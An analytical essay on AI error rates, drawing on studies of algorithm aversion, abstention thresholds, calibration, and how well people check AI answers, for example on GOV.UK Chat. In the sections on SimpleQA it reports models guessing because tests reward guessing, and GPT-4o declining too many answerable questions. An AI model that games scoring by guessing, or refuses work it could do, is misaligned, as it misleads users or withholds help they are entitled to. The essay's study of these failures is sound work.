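People may reject a tool even if it is more accurate than the alternative, because many people forgive a person's mistake more readily than a machine's. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants choose between a forecasting algorithm and a human forecaster, with a reward for accurate forecasts. Participants who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human.

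In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) surveyed radiology staff at their hospital in Copenhagen. The hospital had introduced an AI system that looks for osteoarthritis in knee X-rays, and it misclassified its first patient. At a morning meeting, the researchers asked the staff what error rates they would accept from people and from AI on this task. On average, the staff accepted 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI.

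Those averages come from only 44 people, who included secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists. The researchers excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would narrow the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

Neither the AI nor human readers met the staff's standard for AI. In an earlier test, people disagreed with experts on 10–14% of knee X-rays, and the AI had an error rate of 13%. In effect, the staff wanted the AI to make about half as many mistakes as people did.

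The break-even formula gives one way to interpret the two averages. With an error rate e, the average value of an answer is 1 − e(1 + L), so two sources are equally good when e(1 + L) is the same for both. Accepting an error rate of 11.3% from people but only 6.8% from the AI is therefore consistent if 1 + L is about 1.7 times as large for the AI. If L is 4 for a person's mistake, it would have to be about 7.3 for the AI's. The staff probably did not reason this way, but anyone who wants a stricter standard for machines should be able to explain why a machine's mistake does that much more harm.

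Other medical studies have found similar attitudes. The Swedish women interviewed for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more willing to accept a missed cancer from a radiologist than from AI. Most felt that people naturally make mistakes but technology in healthcare should not. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64.1% of respondents wanted AI that screens for disease to perform better than the average specialist, and 80.1% wanted the same of AI that helps a specialist make a diagnosis. The higher standard for diagnostic tools makes sense because the specialist is already there, so a tool that is no better may add little. A screening tool can be useful without outperforming the specialist if it reaches patients no specialist has time to see.

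The ranking exercise in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions being made by artificial intelligence* gave a different result. Patients with this eye condition cared far more about the error rate, and about whether the decision was checked, than about whether a human or AI made it. People may be less strict with machines when they choose between options with known error rates than when asked how many mistakes they would accept from a machine.

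A stricter standard for the machine is reasonable when users are less likely to notice its mistakes or less able to undo them, because each mistake then does more harm. It is also reasonable when the machine's error rate is less certain. A chatbot that makes 10 errors on 100 test questions could have a true error rate of about 16%, while years of audited calls may have firmly established a helpline's rate at 10%. A cautious operator would want a better test score from the chatbot, or a longer test.

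A feeling that machines ought not to make mistakes is a weaker reason to demand a lower error rate from AI than from people, because acting on it can harm patients. Suppose that human readers are wrong 12% of the time and an AI 9%, with equally harmful mistakes. If a hospital keeps using human readers until an AI's error rate falls to 6.8%, its patients will meanwhile get 30 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 than they would with the 9% AI.

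### The argument from scale

Critics of AI search often multiply the error rate by the number of users. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, and 9% of the AI Overviews in Oumi's February test were wrong. If every search showed an overview, there would be 450 billion wrong ones a year, or about 51 million an hour. A published figure of 225 billion a year is based on the assumption that about half of all searches show an overview. Fewer than 14% of the trending searches that Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran showed one, and at that rate the total would be about 62 billion a year.

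These totals differ sevenfold even though they all assume the same accuracy. The 9% is probably too high for everyday questions, and many searches do not ask a factual question, as when somebody types a shop's name to find its website. Even so, the number of wrong overviews is certainly very large.

Having more users increases a tool's total benefit as well as its total harm, so it doesn't change which is greater. Suppose a tool is right 91% of the time, and a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right answer does good. If L is 4, each answer is worth 0.91 − 0.09 × 4 = 0.55 on average, so a thousand answers are worth 550 and a billion are worth 550 million. If L is 15, each answer does 0.44 of net harm on average, and the tool should not be in use even on a small scale.

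A count of errors also needs a baseline. If people who read web pages themselves would reach the wrong answer 10% of the time, 5 trillion searches a year would mislead them about 57 million times an hour. A tool that gave 51 million wrong answers an hour would be an improvement on that.

This reply assumes that the harm from one person's wrong answer does not depend on how many others received it. That assumption can fail when a tool repeats one error to everybody. Suppose 10,000 people ask the same question about a deadline, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, whether it comes from a helpline adviser or a chatbot. Either service will mislead 1,000 people on average. If the advisers make their errors independently of one another, they will almost certainly mislead between 900 and 1,100 people. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer will mislead either nobody or all 10,000.

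If everyone who misses the deadline has to queue for a hearing, and each additional person delays the others, total delay grows roughly with the square of the number of people misled. The helpline's errors produce about 1,000², or 1 million, units of delay. The chatbot has a 10% chance of producing 10,000², or 100 million, units. That averages 10 million, ten times the helpline's delay at the same error rate. Two of the Swedish women had a similar concern, that a radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day, while a systematic fault in an AI could be catastrophic.

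Repeated errors also make second opinions less useful. Someone who rings a helpline twice and hears two different answers knows that at least one is wrong, but a chatbot may give the same wrong answer both times. The difference is smaller in practice, because a chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the question and human advisers share some mistakes. For example, the 20 wrong answers about joint refunds came from separate visits to American tax offices.

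The number of errors also matters when an error harms somebody other than the user. When Gemini wrongly listed SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics, each additional reader could add to the damage to the broadcaster's reputation, and Gemini's correct answers to those readers on other subjects did not compensate SVT.

A service that answers more questions should make its tool more accurate past the break-even point, because it can spread the cost of improvement over more questions. Even if Google is right that AI Overviews are better than what people used before, it could still be spending far too little on making them more accurate.

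## Letting the system decline to answer

A system can lower its error rate, even if its answers don't improve, by declining the questions it is most likely to get wrong. This reduces coverage, because some people get no answer. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how well the system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and on what people do when the system declines to answer.

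### The trade-off between coverage and errors

The service in the earlier example receives 1,000 questions and gets 11.4% of them wrong if it answers them all. If it declines the 100 questions it is least sure of, the error rate among its answers falls to 6%. If it also declines the next 200, the error rate falls to 2%, and its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 70%. A graph of error rate against coverage is called a risk-coverage curve. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), most researchers use this curve to judge confidence scores.

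The first 100 refusals remove 60 errors and lose 40 right answers. The next 200 remove 40 errors and lose 160 right answers. C. K. Chow described this trade-off in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes that it becomes less rewarding as the desired error rate falls. This is because the system declines its least certain answers first, so each further refusal is more likely to discard a right answer.

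Chow also worked out the optimal rule, which is to decline whenever answering is expected to do more harm than declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which declining is a fifth as harmful as an error, so the system should answer only if it is more than 80% sure.

The rule assumes that the system's probability of being right is known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that these probabilities are usually unknown, and that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. If the system's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, the curve is flat, and declining 300 of the 1,000 questions would leave the error rate at about 11.4%. If the scores rank the answers correctly but are all too high, the curve is unaffected, but the system answers too many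 questions. This second fault is easier to fix, because the operator can test the system and adjust the scores.

### Deriving the answer threshold

The answer threshold comes from the same calculation as the release threshold for people who would otherwise get no answer, applied to one question at a time. If a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −L, answering beats declining when the probability of being right is above

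t = L / (1 + L)

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 give answer thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. The penalty L for a given threshold t is L = t / (1 − t). OpenAI's 2025 preprint on hallucination states this formula correctly but misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, which would give a threshold of 67%.

The SimpleQA results that OpenAI published in 2025 show how much the penalty for wrong answers matters. gpt-5-thinking-mini, which often declined to answer, got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini, which hardly ever declined, got 24% right and 75% wrong.

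| Score per 100 questions | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| Always declining | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, o4-mini is slightly ahead. The order reverses once the penalty for an error exceeds about 4% of the credit for a right answer. With a penalty of 1 or 3, both models do worse than a program that always replies "I don't know". Even the cautious model was right on 46% of the questions it answered, so it answered too many for a 50% threshold. These scores may understate what the models could do, because the questions did not mention a penalty.

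### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, even a tiny chance of being right makes guessing better than declining. Developers use such scores to choose between models, so they tend to select the ones that guess. Of ten widely used tests they reviewed, nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, could give 3 or 4 points out of 10 for "I don't know" but 5 or 6 for a fair answer containing hallucinations.

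Their remedy is to state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. OpenAI's preprint gives India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples of exams that took marks off for wrong answers and told candidates so. The question can instead offer credit for declining. If declining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer and an error earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, which is the same threshold as with a penalty of 3.

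Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on four models, using SimpleQA. They also tried a consistency check, in which a model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and otherwise declines. When the questions did not mention scoring, the check reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, for example, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

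The table gives the average score per question when an error costs 1 point:

| Model | Neither measure | Penalty stated | Consistency check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty and using the check each helped every model. The check also raised scores when the questions did not state the penalty, so the experiment supports penalizing errors more clearly than it supports announcing the penalty. With a stated penalty of zero, the check still improved accuracy slightly, but it did so by picking the better of two answers instead of declining.

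The models declined more often as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so declining every question would have scored higher. SimpleQA's difficulty explains part of this, and newer models such as Gemini 4 Argon decline much more readily. The check catches answers that vary, but a model that has learned the wrong date may give it both times and pass.

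### Whether models follow a stated threshold

An operator could try to set the answer threshold in the chatbot's instructions. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* on 12 versions of four small open models, using an instruction modelled on the one from Kalai and colleagues. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised that share to 91%.

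With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect, lowering the share of questions declined by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the models declined 5.5 points fewer questions at the higher threshold, the opposite of what the instruction asked for. In the worst case, a model's decisions were inconsistent across thresholds on 40% of the questions, such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one. An operator who saw the 91% might conclude that the chatbot was following a strict threshold, when it was mostly responding to the mention of abstaining.

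Moon's main results are for models far smaller than the best commercial ones. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in larger models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Raising the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 should have raised the confidence threshold for answering from 9% to 99%, but the models kept answering nearly every question. Telling them to use their own confidence when deciding made little difference.

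Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reached the more favourable conclusion that confidence affects whether a model declines to answer. They altered the internal signals that represent confidence in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. The model declined 66.5% of multiple-choice questions when the signals were weakest and 7% when they were strongest. The models in the study also declined more often when the researchers told them to use a higher confidence threshold.

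These findings are compatible, because a model can act on its confidence without accurately comparing it with a number in the instructions. Moon notes that GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions in Kumaran and colleagues' test when the stated threshold was 10%. Each question had four options, so a blind guess would have been right 25% of the time, which is above that threshold. Wording also mattered in that test. The instruction that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, and the researchers wrote 20 paraphrases to find one that worked for Gemma. Before relying on an instruction, an operator should therefore test several thresholds and measure how often the chatbot declines and how accurate its remaining answers are.

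### Applying the threshold outside the model

A more dependable method is to let ordinary software decide whether to release an answer. After the model writes an answer, the software prompts it to judge whether that answer is true and reads the probability the model assigns to "true". The software then corrects this probability using the model's results on questions with known answers. If answers scored at 95% were right 70% of the time, for example, it treats 95% as 70%. It releases the answer only if the corrected probability is above the threshold.

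This guarantees that a higher threshold never leads to more answers. In Moon's test, the small models answered 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, and 71% of those answers were right. At 75% they answered 17% of the questions and were right 82% of the time, and at 90% they answered 4% and were right 89% of the time. When the instructions mentioned abstaining, the same models had answered only 7–9% of the questions at every threshold, so at 50% they withheld many useful answers.

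Wang and colleagues tested ten larger models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 or more, an external threshold based on stated confidence improved all ten models' scores, but they all remained below zero. The software applied the threshold correctly, but the models' confidence was too high.

A separately trained checker can do better than asking the model about its own answer. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the model Qwen3-14B to predict which of the original's answers were right. They compared it with an external threshold based on the model's own judgement. Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, coverage on the TriviaQA trivia questions rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, and the error rate among the answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Coverage rose while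 the error rate fell, so the checker must have ranked the answers better.

The gain did not fully carry over to NQ-Open, a different set of questions. The checker answered 9.5% of them and got 43% of those wrong, which put its score slightly below zero, the score for declining every question. Some of the answers marked wrong were correct, but the automatic grader rejected them because they were worded differently. After a person reviewed a sample, the checker's score was still just below zero, though the margin of error included zero.

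Moon found a similar problem when converting confidence scores. With a conversion based on TriviaQA and a threshold of 75%, the models answered 29% of the questions in another set, PopQA, but fewer than 75% of those answers were right. A conversion based on PopQA made the models too cautious on TriviaQA. An operator who sets a threshold using last year's questions could face either problem when a new benefit or a change in the law brings different kinds of questions.

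### Guarantees on errors among the answers given

A threshold can come with a statistical guarantee about the answers it lets through. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, start with a limit on the error rate, such as 5%, and a set of questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, they count the errors among the answers that pass and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. They then choose the threshold that lets the most answers through while keeping the bound within the limit.

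Suppose one threshold lets through 400 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and a looser one lets through 600, of which 24 are wrong. The observed error rates are 2.5% and 4%, both under the 5% limit. The 95% upper confidence bounds on those rates are about 4.2% and 5.6%, so only the stricter threshold qualifies. A full calculation must also account for testing several thresholds, since one might pass by luck.

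How much coverage survives depends on the model. These are some of Dong and Shinnou's results on TriviaQA, from 100 trials with different random divisions of the questions:

| Model | Error rate if it answers everything | Coverage with a 10% limit | Coverage with a 5% limit | Trials in which no threshold met the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 99.9% | 62% | 0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 94% | 72% | 0 |
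| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 83% | 39% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 52% | 24% | 34 |

With a 5% error limit, LLaMA answered more questions than the largest Qwen model, although it made more errors when it answered every question. Its confidence scores were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. An operator with a strict limit should therefore compare models at that limit, since the most accurate model overall may have to decline more often.

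The guarantee holds only if future questions resemble the test questions and the system stays the same. It does not cover the kind of change that caused the thresholds of Moon and of Terven and colleagues to fail. An operator would have to repeat the procedure after changing the model or the documents it searches, and whenever people start asking about new topics.

The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate. Suppose 95% of a service's answers are routine and the other 5% are about legal deadlines. If 4% of the routine answers are wrong, the service can get 24% of the deadline answers wrong and still meet a 5% limit overall. A separate guarantee for deadlines would require the system to answer at least 59 test questions about them and get them all right.

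Finally, the guarantee depends on how answers are marked. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer. That may work for trivia, but an answer about heating payments could resemble the official one and still leave out the income limit.

### Training a model to follow a threshold

Training a model to follow any threshold in its instructions would make external software unnecessary. Earlier attempts mostly failed, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. In a common form of training by trial and error, the model produces several answers to a question, and the training method rewards those that score above the group's average. The method also divides the scores by their spread, which can erase the penalty for wrong answers.

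Suppose half of the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the scores are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the spread is 1, so the adjusted scores are 1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the scores are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the spread is 5, so the adjusted scores are again 1 and −1. The model receives the same training signal, so raising the penalty should have little effect on its behavior.

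He and colleagues removed the division by the spread. They also gradually scaled down the scores at high thresholds during training so that the largest penalties would not dominate. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their smaller model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, averaged over eight tests. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, so the threshold did give control over the model's behavior, but accuracy still fell short of 90%.

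The larger of the two models met its accuracy targets on competition mathematics, but on SimpleQA Verified it fell short by an average of 37 percentage points. When it had to answer every SimpleQA question, it got only about 8% right. A model that was always wrong would have missed the targets by an average of 45 points. The SimpleQA result is more worrying for public information services because they are often asked factual questions like those in the test.

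Training a model to decline can also be unreliable. Moon trained an open model, OLMo 3, to decline according to the threshold, and at a threshold of 75% it then answered about 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the question raised that to more than 93%, and a member of the public could easily type something similar. Terven and colleagues got inconsistent results from training the answering model, while the separate checker improved scores on TriviaQA in all three runs. For now, an external threshold is the safer choice for most operators, provided they keep testing it on recent questions.

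### What declining costs

A refusal removes an error only if the answer would have been wrong. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to decline. The share of questions it answered correctly fell from 63.7% to 30.0%, and the share it got wrong fell from 36.3% to 13.4%, so it lost about three right answers for every two errors it avoided. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

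Letting GPT-4o decline to answer is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If it does more than about 2.2 times as much, declining every question would be better still. The instructions probably made GPT-4o too cautious, since they warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

Declining lost far fewer right answers for each error avoided when Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. By default, the model declined 63.2% of the questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. When each question included an instruction to always give its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Declining therefore lost about one right answer for every ten errors it avoided. The questions were so hard for the model that most of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. An operator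 can run the same comparison by making its system answer the questions it normally declines and having someone mark the answers.

The formula t = L / (1 + L) also assumes that people who are refused an answer don't get one elsewhere. In practice, some will. When users would otherwise turn to another source, the answer threshold, like the release threshold, equals that source's accuracy, provided its errors do the same harm. With L at 4, a chatbot whose users would otherwise turn to a source that is right 60% of the time should answer when its answer is more than 60% likely to be right, instead of 80%. If a refusal sends people to a helpline that is right 90% of the time, but only two thirds of callers get through and the rest give up, the threshold should be about 87%.

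No published study appears to have tracked where people go after a chatbot declines to answer their question. Without that evidence, an operator could justify answering almost anything by arguing that people would otherwise turn to worse sources. The accuracy threshold should also be higher if people are slower to notice a mistake by an official chatbot than one by a relative or a web forum.

A system tends to be least sure of unusual questions, so it will decline to answer people in unusual circumstances more often, and they may also find it hardest to get help elsewhere. An operator that reports only its overall coverage could miss this. For example, GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope, but that figure does not show who asked the other 12%.

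The system can often do something more useful than refuse outright. The alternatives in OpenAI's preprint are expressing doubt, leaving out uncertain details and asking a question. For example, a model that is unsure whether a birthday is September 30 may still be confident that it is in autumn. If a service has staff, the system's confidence scores can also help them decide which answers to check first.

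## How much checking by people removes

Users and reviewers catch some of a tool's errors before anyone acts on them, and the rest are its residual error. If people check a share c of a tool's answers and catch a share d of the errors in them, an error rate of e falls to

residual error rate = e(1 − cd)

For example, if a tool gets 10% of its answers wrong, and users check half of the answers and catch 60% of the errors in that half, the error rate falls to 7%. This calculation assumes that the checked answers are typical. People who check only the answers that look odd will catch more of the obvious errors than it predicts, but almost none of the plausible ones.

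### When checking is worth the effort

Checking takes time, so it pays only if it prevents enough harm. Catching an error saves L, the cost of a wrong answer, so checking pays when

cost of checking an answer < e × d × L

Suppose that L is 4, checkers catch 60% of errors, and checking an answer costs a fifth of the value of a right answer (0.2). Checking is then worthwhile if the error rate is above 8.3%. The table compares a tool that is wrong 9% of the time with an improved version that is wrong 5% of the time.

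| Error rate | Harm that checking would prevent | What users do | Residual error | Total cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.216 | Check everything | 3.6% | 0.2 + 0.036 × 4 = 0.344 |
| 5% | 0.12 | Check nothing | 5% | 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 |

The improved tool leaves users with more errors, but they are better off because they no longer spend time checking. Continuing to check would have brought their total cost to 0.28, which is also lower than before, so they stop only because that reduces the total further. An operator that looked only at the errors left after any checking would wrongly prefer the worse tool.

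This result assumes that users know the error rate and bear all the harm. An executor who acts on a wrong answer about an estate may also harm the heirs. If the full harm is 20 but the executor considers only 4 of it, the executor still stops checking when the error rate falls to 5%, so the improvement in accuracy raises the total cost from 0.92 to 1.00.

People do respond to errors they can see. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 577 people did diagram-drawing tasks with an AI tool that had an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. Those who saw more errors used the tool less. But errors in a diagram are often easy to see, unlike the error in GOV.UK Chat's answer about the heating payment.

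The rule also leaves out right answers that checkers reject by mistake. In the example, checking the 9% tool gains only 0.016 per answer, so wrongly rejecting 2% of the right answers would cancel the gain.

Cook points out that AI output is much easier to check for some tasks than for others. Anyone can see whether a generated image looks right, and a bad one usually does little harm. AI is least suited to tasks where errors are serious and checking takes a lot of work, as with many questions about tax and inheritance.

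### How often users check

Most people say they check AI answers at least sometimes, but few say they always do. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 39 said they never checked and 14 said they always did. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google and the Ad Council asked people to describe their habits in their own words. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 13% said they always did.

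Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents did not check AI answers because an extra step would defeat the purpose of using AI. Others checked at first but stopped as they came to trust it. Another 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious, so they would not catch a plausible answer that left out a condition.

Browsing records suggest that people check much less. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed browsing by 900 American adults during March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When a page had no overview, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

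Even if all those clicks were checks, users would have checked only about 9% of the overviews. If they caught three quarters of the errors in those overviews, an error rate of 9% would fall only to about 8.4%. This estimate leaves out people who checked by running another search, and it includes many searches where a mistake would hardly matter. People may check more when the stakes are high. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 39% said that an important or high-stakes subject was one of their reasons for checking.

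People may not open the sources even when they are told to assess accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge answers from nine AI systems. The students clicked on ChatGPT's references about 12% of the time, and on the other systems' less often. Twelve students are too few to establish a rate, but the result is consistent with the browsing records.

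Users of GOV.UK Chat had further reasons not to check. The Government Digital Service's *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) lists three false beliefs that its researchers found among early users:

- An answer would be wrong only if the user had made a mistake in asking the question.
- The answers could not be wrong, because the information came from GOV.UK.
- Users would be able to spot any inaccuracies.

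The last of these is probably the hardest to correct, because people can accept that the chatbot makes mistakes and still expect to recognize them. That expectation also leads them to read the answer carefully instead of opening the source. The Government Digital Service saw users follow the links to official guidance during testing, but has not published how often they did.

### How many errors people catch

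People who check AI answers still miss errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge AI answers about three articles on threatened animals. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong but plausible. One group had the full article, another had the three passages most relevant to each answer, and the third had an explanation written by a second AI.

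| What participants could consult | Seconds per judgement | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 74% | 9% | 11% |
| Three passages | 33 | 81% | 16% | 9% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 40% | 2% | 21% |

The last three columns follow from the average accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report. The three groups judged a similar share of answers correctly, between 81% and 86%, but differed widely in how many errors they let through. The AI explanations saved time but led participants to accept most of the wrong answers. The researchers had told the second AI to justify each answer, so a neutral explanation might lead people to accept fewer wrong ones.

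If a right answer is worth about four minutes of somebody's time, the 46 seconds spent checking with the full article take up about 0.19 of that value, close to the 0.2 in the worked example. Checking a government answer would often take longer, because the official guidance may be several pages long.

The short passages helped less with complicated answers. When an answer was a list or a summary, participants with the full article did best, though their lead over those with passages could have been due to chance. A passage can leave out the same exception as the answer it is used to check.

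These catch rates come from people whose only task was to look for errors, and Irons and colleagues excluded those who did not open the supporting material. People who only read an answer notice far fewer errors. In an experiment with 5,151 American adults, Warren and colleagues showed each participant a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some of the answers were wrong, including one that recommended starting a blood pressure drug at five times the usual dose. On a five-point scale of accuracy, participants rated the right answers 3.78 on average and the wrong ones 3.63.

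People can also miss errors in answers they could work out for themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave participants reasoning puzzles and a chatbot rigged to be wrong about half the time. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, 359 participants in one experiment followed the chatbot's advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. In a later experiment, some participants received a small bonus for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, up from 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The chatbot was wrong more often than an ordinary service would be, but users of an ordinary service rarely get immediate feedback.

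Even experts can be misled by an AI tool's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and those who received suggestions with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones.

People can also doubt an answer without checking it. In the study *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance*, researchers planted misinformation in a chatbot's answers and gave participants a search engine on the same screen. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review this and similar studies in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They note that the participants who relied most on the chatbot sometimes hesitated over the misinformation but accepted it anyway.

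### Deciding which answers to review

An organization can require its staff to check a tool's output, but reviewing everything may cost more than the tool saves. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much review AI tools need on six document tasks from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund or screening names against a list. Ahuja ran each task with four models and three setups, for 72 configurations in all. In the first setup, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage and state its confidence for each item. The third added a step in which the model checked its own work.

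Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed a demonstration by getting everything right in one run on one case. Only 32 passed a stricter production test, which required 99% accuracy, the same output every time, citations that appeared in the source, and higher confidence scores for right items than for wrong ones. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration, 22 fell short on accuracy, and the other three failed only because their output changed between runs. The thresholds are Ahuja's view, as a practitioner, of what a regulated firm needs, and Ahuja does not derive them from the cost of errors.

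Ahuja then calculated how much of the output people would have to review to keep residual error at or below 1%. Reviewers would start with the items in which the tool was least confident. Ahuja set the cut-off using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Setup | Accuracy | Share needing review | Stayed within the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 |
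| Citations, confidence and self-checking | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 |

The plain setup needed full review because nothing showed which items were doubtful. Adding citations and confidence halved the review work but slightly lowered accuracy. Adding self-checking reduced the review work a little further but nearly doubled the running time. The setup with self-checking broke the limit in only one more case than the setup without it, which is too small a difference to show that it is less safe.

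The tools' confidence scores were of limited use on some tasks. When the tools summarized real company filings, a correct item had a higher confidence score than an incorrect one only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. A firm that used those scores to choose which half of its reviews to skip would be choosing almost at random.

Ahuja also assumes that reviewers correct every error they look at. If they caught only 74% of errors, as participants with the full article did in Irons and colleagues' experiment, the setup with citations and confidence would leave about 2% of items wrong, twice the limit. If they caught 60%, reviewing every item from the plain setup would still leave about 1.5% wrong. Professional reviewers may do better, but a firm should test them with planted errors before relying on them to meet a limit.

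### Warnings and links to sources

A public chatbot has no reviewer between the answer and the user, so operators add warnings and links instead. The Government Digital Service first put a warning on GOV.UK Chat's start page and then on a page of its own, but neither worked well enough. It replaced them with a series of timed messages, then made users choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". Just under 80% of research participants then understood that answers could be inaccurate, a much higher share than before, though the researchers had also changed how they asked the question.

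The app version is shorter. One of its three introductory screens says that AI can make mistakes and encourages people to check the sources (Government Digital Service, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, 2026). The official page *About GOV.UK Chat* tells users to double-check their answers. It also says that the chatbot uses only GOV.UK guidance, which is useful to know but could reinforce the belief that the answers cannot be wrong.

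People can understand a warning without changing what they do. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 medical students to diagnose three ambiguous cases, then showed them contrary advice attributed to ChatGPT. The students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% without it. They were already sceptical, which left little room for a warning to work. The margin of error is also wide enough that the warning could have halved or doubled the rate of changes.

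Some evidence supports warnings. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* describes an experiment with 400 people in which a permanent disclaimer improved decisions about when to trust AI advice on questions from the American law school admission test, but not on estimating quantities from images. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising, though few studies have tested it. For example, GOV.UK Chat could warn that its answers often leave out exceptions for people with several sources of income.

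Confidence labels have a similar weakness. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants rated answers labelled high-confidence only 0.15 points more accurate than those labelled low-confidence. Some of the people they interviewed took a confidence score as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant that the AI had already verified the answer, which would give them less reason to check it themselves.

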